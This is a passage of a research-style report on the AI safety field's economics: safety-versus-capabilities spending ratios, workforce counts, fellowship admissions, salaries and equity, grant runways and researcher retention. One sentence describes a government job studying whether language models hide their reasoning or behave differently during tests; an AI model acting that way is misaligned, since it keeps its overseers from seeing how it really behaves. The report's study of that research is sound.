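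Some comparisons use promised spending instead, but estimates for a single company can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Tully counted $630 billion in Anthropic's seven infrastructure contracts, about 70% of which cannot be cancelled. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, put the company's compute commitments at about $800 billion. A few days later, Nolan reported $895.4 billion for all its commitments, using an amended version of the filing. These sums cover many years, so dividing one year's safety grants by them would produce a tiny, meaningless percentage. The safety figures also include multi-year commitments, which creates a milder form of the same problem.

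Total spending is also a poor measure of capabilities spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Using the $34 billion instead of the $19 billion for research would cut the safety share by almost half, because it would count advertising as capabilities work. Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter of 2026 include $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. A ratio based on total expenses would count that as capabilities spending, even if some of the donations went to AI safety.

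### Shares of staff and of published research

Comparing headcounts avoids having to divide compute between safety and capabilities. Arb Research's 2025 review gives an upper limit for each company's safety team as a share of all staff. It also averages each company's safety scores from three outside raters, including the Future of Life Institute, and lists some of each company's safety publications.

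| Company | Safety team as a share of staff | Average outside safety score | Safety publications listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | 51% | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | Under 3% | 27% | 14 |
| OpenAI | Under 3% | 33% | 13 |
| Meta | Under 2% | 17% | 6 |
| xAI | Under 1% | 17% | None |

The companies with higher upper limits on their share of safety staff also tend to have better scores and more publications. This is some evidence that the staff share reflects real differences in effort, but there are only five companies, and the raters may reward companies for publishing more. The limits are also loose, since "under 5%" could mean 4.9% or 1%.

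Safety researchers' share of a company's staff can also fall while their number rises. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It has since hired thousands of people, many of them to sell and support its products. Hiring more salespeople would lower the safety share without taking anything away from the safety team. Safety researchers' share of research staff would be a better measure here, but the companies do not publish it.

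Headcounts also leave out the work that AI systems do. Arb Research half-jokingly labels its staff row "Not counting the AIs", but the omission matters more as companies hand more of their research to models. Ten safety researchers with a large compute budget and hundreds of AI agents may get more done than fifty without them, yet they would count for only a fifth as much in a comparison of staff numbers.

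Published research gives another comparison. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles were about safety, based on data up to 2022. The count covers universities and companies worldwide, so it includes articles by many researchers whom no safety funder pays. The data predate most of the growth in funding, and the estimate depends on how the analysts classified papers that are only partly about safety.

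A count of articles also misses much of what the companies write. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts a lot of its public safety work into system cards, documents of up to 60 pages that it publishes with new models. Other researchers post their results on forums or company blogs. Arb tries to include these too, but warns that its figures are off by an unknown amount because it uses only public information.

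Companies are more secretive about capabilities research than about safety research. A company that discovers a cheaper way to train a model has good reason to keep it from competitors, while publishing a safety result does it little harm and may improve its reputation. Safety's share of the leading companies' published papers is therefore likely to be higher than its share of the research they do. Anthropic's 21 listed publications show that it publishes a lot of safety research, but they are weak evidence of how its researchers divide their time.

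### Does a low ratio mean too little safety research?

People usually quote the ratio to show that the world spends too little on safety, and they have a reasonable argument. If every advance in capabilities creates new ways for a system to go wrong, safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research, which is hard with a few cents for every dollar spent on capabilities. The two fields also recruit many of the same people, and a company with a budget dozens of times larger can outbid a nonprofit laboratory for almost anyone.

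One weakness of this argument is that a dollar spent on capabilities and a dollar spent on safety mostly buy different things. Capabilities budgets go largely to compute. Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were about $32.5 billion, excluding the charge for donations, and about $19 billion of that was for compute and infrastructure. Nine months' worth of the 2026 philanthropic and government total is about $1.3 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's expenses. Excluding Anthropic's compute and infrastructure raises that to about 9%. Even 9% probably understates the safety share, because the remaining expenses include sales and administration.

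Some safety research needs very little compute. A mathematician who studies whether a training method could guarantee honest behaviour mostly needs a salary and colleagues. Other projects test existing models by changing their instructions and recording what they do, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. A researcher who pays to use a commercial model benefits from the billions spent building it, so part of the capabilities budget also supports safety research.

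This does not hold for all of the field. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and testing a safety method on them can require training all or part of such a model several times. The gap in compute limits these experiments, and money alone may not remove that limit, because researchers also need a company's permission to work on its model's internals. The ratio would be a better guide if it covered only this kind of research, but nobody publishes the figures.

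Changes in the price of compute can also affect the ratio. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. Part of the rise in its bill therefore reflects higher prices, and paying more for the same chips does not increase the need for safety research. The ratio would also improve if chips became cheaper, even if the companies trained the same models.

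Work that serves both safety and capabilities complicates the comparison most. A company could count the cost of RLHF, for example, as either. If OpenAI and Anthropic counted RLHF and similar work as safety spending, and it made up another 10% of their $86 billion, the most inclusive ratio for 2026 would rise from 3.5% to about 13%, even though no researcher's work had changed.

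## How many people do this work, and how do they get in?

Stephen McAleese's organisation-by-organisation tally is the most detailed public count of the AI safety workforce. He counted about 620 full-time equivalents in technical work in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and roughly another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100.

### How McAleese counted

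McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, to search for organisations. He then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he described as an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents.

McAleese's list has 70 technical organisations, 68 of them still active. More than half have five people or fewer. UK AISI is the largest, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR 31 and Google DeepMind 30. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. Another version of his count gives 604 instead of 620.

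McAleese also fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025, which shows the workforce growing by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. His method assigns each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. Someone who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

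Overestimating headcounts for the early years makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 27% a year, but some of that increase comes from organisations he had missed the first time. One reader estimated from staff numbers and published papers that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, the safety workforce was probably shrinking relative to the capabilities workforce.

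### Who the count leaves out

A university researcher in technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out others who work on AI safety. Many academics do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and the researcher suggested looking at Chinese institutes and at American centres for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that his total was only a proxy. He said his data would miss, for example, a language model researcher who spends part of the week on alignment methods, and that he might add a category for such people.

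The count also includes some people who don't do research. It lists 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a Berkeley centre that hosts researchers and runs a fellowship. The academic critic expected the omissions to outweigh these additions.

The largest undercount is probably in company teams. McAleese listed a total of 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, less than 15% of his overall count. Readers thought this was low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, had judged their size partly from their publications, and might not have kept up with the companies' growth. Arb Research's upper limits for safety staff would allow about 400 people at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, compared with the 55 he listed. Using those limits would raise his overall count to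 about 965.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. His first count had fewer than 50 people in 2016 and his second had more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese was still finding long-established researchers at the same rate, the true number for 2025 was 50% to 100% higher than his figure, or between 930 and 1,240. But McAleese had also changed his method. In the first count, he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in the second he used its current staff size for every year. That change alone would raise the figures for 2016, which weakens the evidence that he had missed people.

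Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson presents this as a rough estimate, but a large airliner seats 300 to 400 people, which is close to Arb Research's limits for Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding 21% to McAleese's total gives about 750 for September 2026. The true increase may well be larger, because funding grew much faster.

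### Courses for beginners

Alignment research has no standard entry qualification. Many people start with a short course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI strategy in five days and technical AI safety in six. The courses are fairly easy to get into, and taking one helps with applications to more selective programmes.

People who need engineering skills often go on to ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London. It teaches the basics of deep learning, how transformers (the design behind most language models) work, and how to study a model's internals. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), ARENA pays for participants' travel, visas, accommodation and meals. It also publishes its whole curriculum, so software engineers can work through it in the evenings while keeping their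 jobs.

### Mentored fellowships

Fellowships are the main way into the field for most newcomers. A trainee works on a research project under an experienced mentor, usually aiming to publish a paper. Some fellowships are part-time and remote, while others amount to short research jobs.

| Programme | Format | Places | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Stipend | Direct cost per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
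| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, full-time, mainly in Berkeley and London | About 120 per cohort | 2,203 for summer 2026 | 5.7% | $5,000 a month | About $30,000 |
| SPAR | Three months, part-time, remote | 309 in autumn 2025 | About 900 to 2,400, implied | 13% to 33% | None | No figure |
| Pivotal | Nine weeks, full-time, in London | About 25 per cohort | About 800, implied | About 3% | £6,000 to £8,000 in total | £10,500 to £12,500 |
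| Anthropic Fellows | Four months, full-time | More than 200 since early 2025 | Over 2,000 in one round | About 1.6% | Paid | $60,000 for compute alone |

The cost column leaves out staff, offices and meals, so the full costs are higher. For autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend plus $8,000 a month for compute, which together come to about $30,000 over ten weeks before housing and travel. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records an earlier grant of $3.4 million for two cohorts. If those cohorts had at least 100 fellows in total, the grant was worth at most $34,000 per fellow, though other donors may have contributed.

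Pivotal's figure is the stipend plus £2,000 for accommodation and travel and at least £2,500 for compute, as listed in its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. About 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, which cost extra. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months that comes to about $60,000, twice what a MATS fellow receives in stipend and compute together.

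MATS has published the most detail about how it chooses people. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the applicants for summer 2026 through three stages:

1. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. A language model graded the remaining 1,991 against written criteria. For experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Research experience in a distant subject counted for only 60% of its full value. This stage removed 1,187 people.
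3. The other 804 applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list.

The second stage eliminated more than half of all applicants before any mentor considered them. Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so a rejection at that stage is weak evidence that someone lacks ability.

Applicants could choose several tracks. About 6.4% of those who chose experimental research received an offer, compared with 5.2% for theory and 2.2% for compute infrastructure.

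MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 for its seventh cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. Both MATS and Pivotal have added places, which has offset some of the extra demand. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

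SPAR is easier to enter because it is part-time and has many mentors. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects seems to help, but with diminishing returns, since the chance per application was about 9% in the first group and 4% in the last.

SPAR has been growing quickly. Kairos, which runs it, reported 80 projects for its 309 trainees that autumn. By spring 2026 SPAR had more than 130 projects, enough for about 500 trainees at the same ratio. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million for its programmes.

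Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite the number of applicants. More money alone would not fill those places, which matters for the dispute over whether the field is short of funding or of people. To find strong applicants, Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts.

### Doctorates and career changes

About 125 of the 620 people in McAleese's count, or a fifth, work in university groups. Doctoral students in these groups learn research over several years, with a supervisor and usually a stipend, while most fellowships last only a few months. The disadvantage is that a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not finish until 2030 or later.

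Fellowships generally don't require a doctorate. Anthropic tells applicants that they need no PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning, and it has taken fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But competition sets a higher standard in practice. By one informal estimate, the typical person accepted to a full-time fellowship has already published a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or done something comparable. Doctoral students have more opportunity to write such papers than people in ordinary jobs.

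Between MATS's sixth and ninth cohorts, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. Only 8% are listed at doctoral level in the tenth cohort's data, but about a quarter of applicants are unclassified, so the apparent drop is probably an error.

Software engineers can move into technical safety work because most of it consists of experiments on language models, which require people who can write reliable code and run training jobs. Engineers use the same skills in capabilities work. Those who lack research experience can gain some through part-time programmes such as SPAR while keeping their jobs.

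Constellation's Astra Fellowship is for people ready to move into this work full-time. It lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and does not require previous AI safety experience, according to cleverhack. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026 for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Machine learning researchers with several publications may not need a fellowship and can apply directly for jobs.

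In an analysis of vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, nearly half of the positions at AI companies required information security skills. Few programmes train people for that work, so the companies have to recruit mainly from the wider security industry.

### What newcomers learn to work on

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) examines the subjects of fellowship projects. Garg had been applying for fellowships, mostly without success, and wanted to know what kinds of research the field was training people to do. Garg used public lists of projects and mentors at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, which recruits teams for research projects, and labelled each project with its themes.

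Mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal steps, is the first theme in Garg's findings. It is also part of ARENA's curriculum, so many newcomers meet it before choosing a speciality. Lists of projects show what mentors offer, which may differ from what trainees end up doing. These lists also give more weight to large programmes such as SPAR.

MATS's training strongly favours experiments over theory. Of the 126 people who received an offer for summer 2026, 107 had selected the experimental track and 36 had selected theory, with some selecting both.

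Jobs follow a similar pattern. McAleese classified organisations with about 120 staff as working on interpretability, but that count includes all 40 people he listed at Anthropic, some of whom do other safety research. He listed only eight people at active organisations that specialise in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and act, so someone who trains in that subject has very few potential employers.

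### More trainees than new posts

A workforce of 620 growing by 21% a year adds about 130 posts annually, not counting replacements for people who leave. According to an estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, or 15 to 19 for every added post.

Part-time trainees account for much of this imbalance, and some of them may not want a full-time job yet. But the full-time programmes alone also train more people than the estimated number of new posts. MATS has room for about 360 fellows a year across three cohorts, and Anthropic has averaged about 120 a year. With one Pivotal cohort, the total is about 500, or nearly four for each new post.

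Undercounting explains part of the gap. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of 360 fellows did so, MATS alone would supply nearly 290 people a year, more than twice the 130 posts. Some would take policy jobs or start doctorates, and the 80% may overstate the programme's success. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile unless there are more posts than McAleese found. If the true workforce was between 930 and 1,240, growth of 21% would create 195 to 260 posts a year.

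The fellowship total also counts some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139 of 647 alumni (21.5%) had completed more than one fellowship. If each of them did exactly two, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowships would correspond to about 1,650 to 2,060 people. The real number could be lower, because people often use a part-time fellowship to qualify for a full-time one.

Fellows also do research while they are training. Over a year, 360 MATS fellows working ten weeks each provide the equivalent of about 70 full-time researchers, not counting extensions. McAleese's figure of 20 for MATS appears to leave most of this out. A fellow who moves from one programme to another could spend a year or more doing paid safety research without holding a post that he counts.

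Other trainees find work that the count was not meant to include. Non-technical AI safety was growing by about 30% a year from a base of 500, which implies another 150 posts a year. However, governance fellowships also produce several hundred graduates a year who compete for those posts. Some fellows join capabilities teams or return to their previous jobs.

Departures create openings without enlarging the field. If 10% of the 620 people left each year, employers would need 62 replacements, and total openings would rise from 130 to about 190.

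Even on generous assumptions, there are far fewer openings than trainees. A workforce of 1,240 that grew by 27% a year and lost 10% of its members would have about 460 openings, or one for every four trainees after allowing for repeat fellowships. Much faster hiring in 2026 could change that. If the new grants doubled the workforce within a year, they would create 620 posts on McAleese's figures. But many of those posts would go to experienced people, because organisations that are short of senior researchers have few people to supervise beginners and prefer to hire people who can already work independently.

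## What do the jobs pay, and how long is the money promised for?

Organisations short of experienced researchers compete for them partly on pay. By mid-2026 one nonprofit, the evaluator METR, was advertising higher salaries for technical staff than OpenAI was. Universities and the British government offered far less. AI companies still pay the most in total because they also give staff shares in the company, which can be worth several times a year's salary.

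### Salaries

Job advertisements from 2026 allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* are for people who run experiments on language models. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* and Resolution's *Research Engineer* require similar skills, while the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, advertises its *Researcher* job for theorists. The government job, UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, involves studying whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests. At universities, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* requires a doctorate, and the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* is a more junior post.

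| Employer | Place | Advertised salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $350,000 to $500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | $250,000 to $445,000 | Yes |
| METR | Berkeley | $286,000 to $503,000 | No |
| Resolution, levels 3 to 5 | Berkeley | $236,000 to $451,000 | No |
| Alignment Research Center | Berkeley | $150,000 to $400,000 | No |
| UC Berkeley | Berkeley | $124,200 to $156,000 | No |
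| UK AISI, levels 4 and 5 | London | £85,000 to £115,000 (about $115,000 to $155,000) | No |
| University of Oxford | Oxford | £35,681 to £39,424 (about $48,000 to $53,000) | No |

Four of these employers are in Berkeley, so living costs cannot explain the differences in what they pay. METR's lowest salary is 83% higher than the top of UC Berkeley's range.

METR also raised its pay quickly. In March, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, $50,000 to $100,000 below Anthropic's range. By June, METR had raised this range by about 12% to 14%. In August, it offered the same raised range for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a role for engineers who test new models.

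The rise from Timaeus to Resolution was steeper. In January 2026, Timaeus advertised a remote job, *Research Scientist*, at $50 to $100 an hour, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Five months later, several of its leaders helped found Resolution, where the lowest research salary in Berkeley is $236,000. Resolution pays remote staff less. A level 3 engineer working remotely would earn $141,000, which is within Timaeus's old range, so part of the increase is the cost of bringing people to California.

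Resolution's pay scale goes up to $930,000 at level 7, but few recruits will earn that. According to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, researchers who can run a well-defined project on their own typically join at level 3 or 4, and those who can lead a broader area typically join at level 5. Higher levels are for exceptional candidates.

Coefficient Giving has encouraged this trend by asking its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including "higher salaries to compete for top talent". Government pay scales are harder to change. UK AISI's highest salary is £145,000 (about $196,000), which is less than Resolution pays at level 3 in Berkeley.

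UK AISI's pension narrows the gap a little. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, but base salary is only about half of a researcher's pay, and the rest is a "technical allowance". At level 4 the contribution is about £12,800 a year, or 13% to 15% of total salary. METR offers to match retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page, and Resolution contributes 4% whether or not the employee saves anything.

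Job advertisements show what employers offer, which may differ from what their staff earn. They also come disproportionately from organisations with enough money to expand and leave out small nonprofits that cannot afford to hire, so typical nonprofit pay is probably lower than these figures suggest.

### Equity

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Adding that to the salary range for its alignment researchers gives total pay of $1.75 million to $1.95 million, about four-fifths of it in shares.

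The average probably overstates what a typical researcher receives, because a few very large awards can raise it a lot. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most researchers at the leading companies earn about $1 million a year in total. At that level, equity would still be more than half of an OpenAI researcher's pay. The middle of METR's range is about $395,000, so the OpenAI researcher earns between two and a half and nearly five times as much, even though METR pays the higher salary.

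Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 produced much larger sums. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. Staff built up these holdings over several years while the company's value rose sharply, so they are a poor guide to what a new recruit will earn. The holdings are also very uneven, with at least 400 early employees set to have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

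Shares can also lose their value. Fore (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, that Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may help the company identify people who would stay for the work.

Researchers who can sell their equity can live on the proceeds. Someone who left a company with $1 million after tax could draw UC Berkeley's lowest salary, $124,200 a year, for eight years. People who have spent their careers in universities or small nonprofits rarely have that much saved, so they depend much more on the next grant.

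Nonprofits may not have to match the companies' total pay to hire good people. Epoch AI partly attributes the highest pay, more than $30 million a year, to the superstar effect, in which a slightly better researcher can be worth a great deal to a company whose product has a billion users. Scarce compute adds to this effect because a company can run only a few large experiments at a time, and two people who choose them slightly less well cannot easily replace the person who chooses best. A researcher who earns ten times as much as a colleague may therefore be only a little better, which helps a nonprofit that can afford the colleague. But a nonprofit with little compute also needs people who choose experiments well.

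### How Resolution began

Resolution is the clearest attempt to build a nonprofit that can compete with the companies for senior researchers. Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau joined them from UK AISI's alignment team, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported the launch under the words "alignment is not on track". The founders opened their announcement more cautiously, writing that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready in time for superintelligence.

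Resolution began its case for a new organisation by arguing that the AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, which gives little assurance that the same methods will work on much more powerful systems. It wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system. Some of its researchers study how neural networks learn, and others look for training methods that are mathematically guaranteed to make unsafe behaviour rare, given enough training and data. The founders accept that every one of these projects could fail.

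The founders wanted a large organisation partly for financial reasons. AI companies may refuse to share unreleased models with outsiders who lack strong security, and one large laboratory can spread the cost of security over many projects. A large organisation is also easier for a big donor to fund. The founders considered joining an AI company instead, but thought they could speak more freely from outside if they found that alignment was harder than expected.

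At launch they hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving offered more than they had asked for. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the $160 million grant on 10 July and put it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, so the talks must have started by the end of May, before the public launch.

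Only the $108 million base grant is certain, and Resolution has not published the number of hires or the amount of compute that would release the other $52 million. The condition protects Coefficient from paying for a laboratory that cannot find enough good people, but also gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly. Resolution's *Operations Staff* describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months, much faster than the original plan.

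That growth may hurt other employers. Resolution has acknowledged that the field is short of experienced researchers who could found new teams and that recruiting them may add to the shortage. It does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so it offers few jobs to the thousands of people leaving fellowships.

### How long $108 million lasts

The grant announcement gave no end date, so how long Resolution's money lasts depends on how fast it spends. Suppose a typical researcher is at level 4 in Berkeley, on $346,000. The 4% retirement contribution brings that to about $360,000. A reasonable guess for payroll taxes, health insurance, office space and other overheads is another $140,000, which makes the total cost $500,000 a year per researcher.

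At that cost, $108 million pays for 216 researcher-years if none of it is spent on compute, or 108 if half is. The table also shows a cheaper case, based on Timaeus's pay before the grant, and a more expensive one, based on level 6.

| Yearly cost per researcher | Researcher-years with no compute | Researcher-years with half spent on compute | Runway for 60 people with half spent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
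| $200,000 | 540 | 270 | 4.5 years |
| $500,000 | 216 | 108 | 1.8 years |
| $800,000 | 135 | 68 | 1.1 years |

Whom Resolution hires therefore matters as much as its compute budget. Moving from the Timaeus-like cost to the level 4 cost shortens the runway by 60%, more than spending half the money on compute would.

Half may be too much to allow for compute. In the middle case, it would give each researcher $500,000 of compute a year, while Anthropic's fellows get about $180,000 a year. At the fellows' rate, each Resolution researcher would cost $680,000 a year, and the $108 million would buy about 159 researcher-years, enough for 60 people for 2.6 years. Resolution plans no large training runs, but it expects to use AI heavily to automate its research, so its researchers could each need much more compute than a fellow.

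Other assumptions have smaller effects. A team that grew steadily from 10 people to 60 over its first six months would save enough to extend the runway by two or three months. Operations staff earn $198,000, so counting them at the same cost as researchers makes the runway look slightly too short. The small budget for regranting shortens the runway.

The extra $52 million would add about ten months in the middle case, again assuming half is spent on compute. But Resolution gets that money only if it hires well or needs more compute, and either would raise its spending. If the early research succeeds, Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its original target, so it may have to show results well before the first grant runs out.

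### How long other support lasts

Company jobs usually have no end date, but most other support comes with a fixed term.

| Support | Amount | Length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | $5,000 a month | 10 to 12 weeks | The fellow needs an extension, a grant or a job |
| Visiting post at the Alignment Research Center | A salary | 1 to 3 months | About half receive a full-time offer |
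| BlueDot career transition grant | About $59,000 on average | Several months to a year | The researcher applies elsewhere |
| Canadian alignment award | $165,000 per project | One year | A second year is possible |
| UC Berkeley research post | $124,200 to $156,000 a year | One year | Extension depends on performance and funding |
| University of Oxford research post | £35,681 to £39,424 a year | Until 1 October 2027 | Extension depends on a project review and funding |
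| Redwood Research grant | More than $70 million | Two years | Coefficient Giving reconsiders |
| Epoch AI grant | $68 million | Three years | Coefficient Giving reconsiders |

The students and assistants hired with the Canadian awards bear most of the risk, since a one-year award cannot by itself pay for a doctorate. The researchers who lead the projects are more secure. Brooks names four at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, three of whom hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. They also receive compute and expert support.

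Redwood's grant is at the other extreme. Coefficient's staff encouraged Redwood to propose a bigger budget so that it could expand.

The resulting grant is worth at least $35 million a year. At $500,000 per person, it would support 70 researchers if none of the money went to compute, or 35 if half did. Two years of funding is a long time for someone used to six-month grants, but a laboratory that grows to this size will need another $35 million a year starting in 2028 to keep the same staff. Few funders could replace Coefficient at that scale. Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, has an extra year before it faces the same problem.

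### What short or personal funding costs a researcher

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund gave individuals and small projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The largest grant would have covered about 19 months at UC Berkeley's lowest salary, if none of it went to benefits or compute. In the fund's last months, applicants had to expect delays.

An independent researcher also has to replace the benefits an employer would provide. Resolution gives its Berkeley staff health insurance, five weeks of paid holiday and unlimited sick leave. METR provides 21 weeks of parental leave. A grant that matches a salary is worth less than the job, because the researcher must buy insurance and save for retirement out of it, and illness uses up funded time. American grantees who are self-employed for tax purposes also pay the employer's share of payroll tax.

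UK AISI offers its employees similar protection, but UK AISI's *Careers* says benefits may differ for consultants and people on secondment. Someone can therefore work at a well-funded institute without all the security of a permanent post.

Visa rules can prevent foreign researchers from working independently. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, and a researcher with only a personal grant has no employer. Most employers are also subject to a yearly cap on these visas. The Alignment Research Center is exempt from the cap, and METR expects that it can usually sponsor exempt visas too. Researchers who move from an exempt nonprofit to an AI company can become subject to the cap, which makes it harder for them to replace one source of funding with another. UK AISI sponsors visas for people of almost any nationality in technical roles,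 but it had no technical vacancies in November 2026.

Applications take time away from research, and the burden is heaviest for people with small grants. An application to Coefficient typically takes 20 hours. A laboratory can secure years of funding for dozens of people with that work, while an individual may spend the same time to fund only themselves. Competition increases the total time spent per award. If each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project took 20 hours, applicants between them spent about 270 hours for every award, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The true figure could be higher, because shortlisted applicants had more to do.

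Researchers on short grants have to apply for their next grant early. If Coefficient took three months to investigate an application and then its median 2024 wait to pay, a researcher on a six-month grant would have to apply within the first ten weeks to avoid a gap in income. By then, an experimental researcher might have some early results, but a mathematician working on a hard proof might have nothing to show. Some smaller funders decide within days, so researchers can apply to them later.

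These problems follow from the terms of grants and jobs, but the terms do not show how many people are affected. Personal accounts are a weak guide to the number, because people who found funding easily have less reason to describe the process. Garg, for example, is only one fellowship applicant at the start of a career. A funder's survey of its own grantees would understate the problems, because it would miss everyone the funder turned down, and grantees hoping for renewal might hesitate to complain.

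Resolution's founders have asked for ideas on how the field could create "postdoc-like positions" for younger researchers who want to pursue their own projects. A post of two or three years with a salary and benefits would remove most of the costs that independent researchers now bear. At $200,000 each per year, including overheads, 100 such posts would cost $20 million a year, about 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

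## Do researchers stay in the field?

Most people who train in AI safety seem to stay in it for at least the first year or two. Published follow-ups of fellowship alumni usually find that 75% to 80% are still in the field. But these follow-ups rely heavily on alumni who answer surveys or list their fellowships online, and the true figure for the first four MATS programmes could be from 36% to 90%. Evidence on experienced staff comes mainly from resignations at OpenAI, where nearly half of those working on long-term AI risks left within months in 2024. Several of the best-known people who left now do safety work elsewhere.

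### What happened to the trainees

| Follow-up | People covered | Source of the information | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Alumni's answers | 78%, counting only alignment and control |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 alumni | Alumni's answers | 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort |
| Nine fellowships | 647 current and past fellows | LinkedIn profiles | About 80% |
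| BlueDot course, 2022 | All 342 people accepted | Online searches and a survey | 36%, up from 5% at the start |
| MATS website, 2026 | Alumni since late 2021 | MATS | 75% |

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

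Of the 56 people who had stayed, 21 were independent researchers, who had the least secure funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to support many people in their position, has since closed. Some of the 21 may now have jobs, and others may have left the field. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years without success and found short-term grants "too stressful".

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It later counted 446 fellows to date when advertising its summer 2026 programme, so the response rate was probably below 30%. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and it treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

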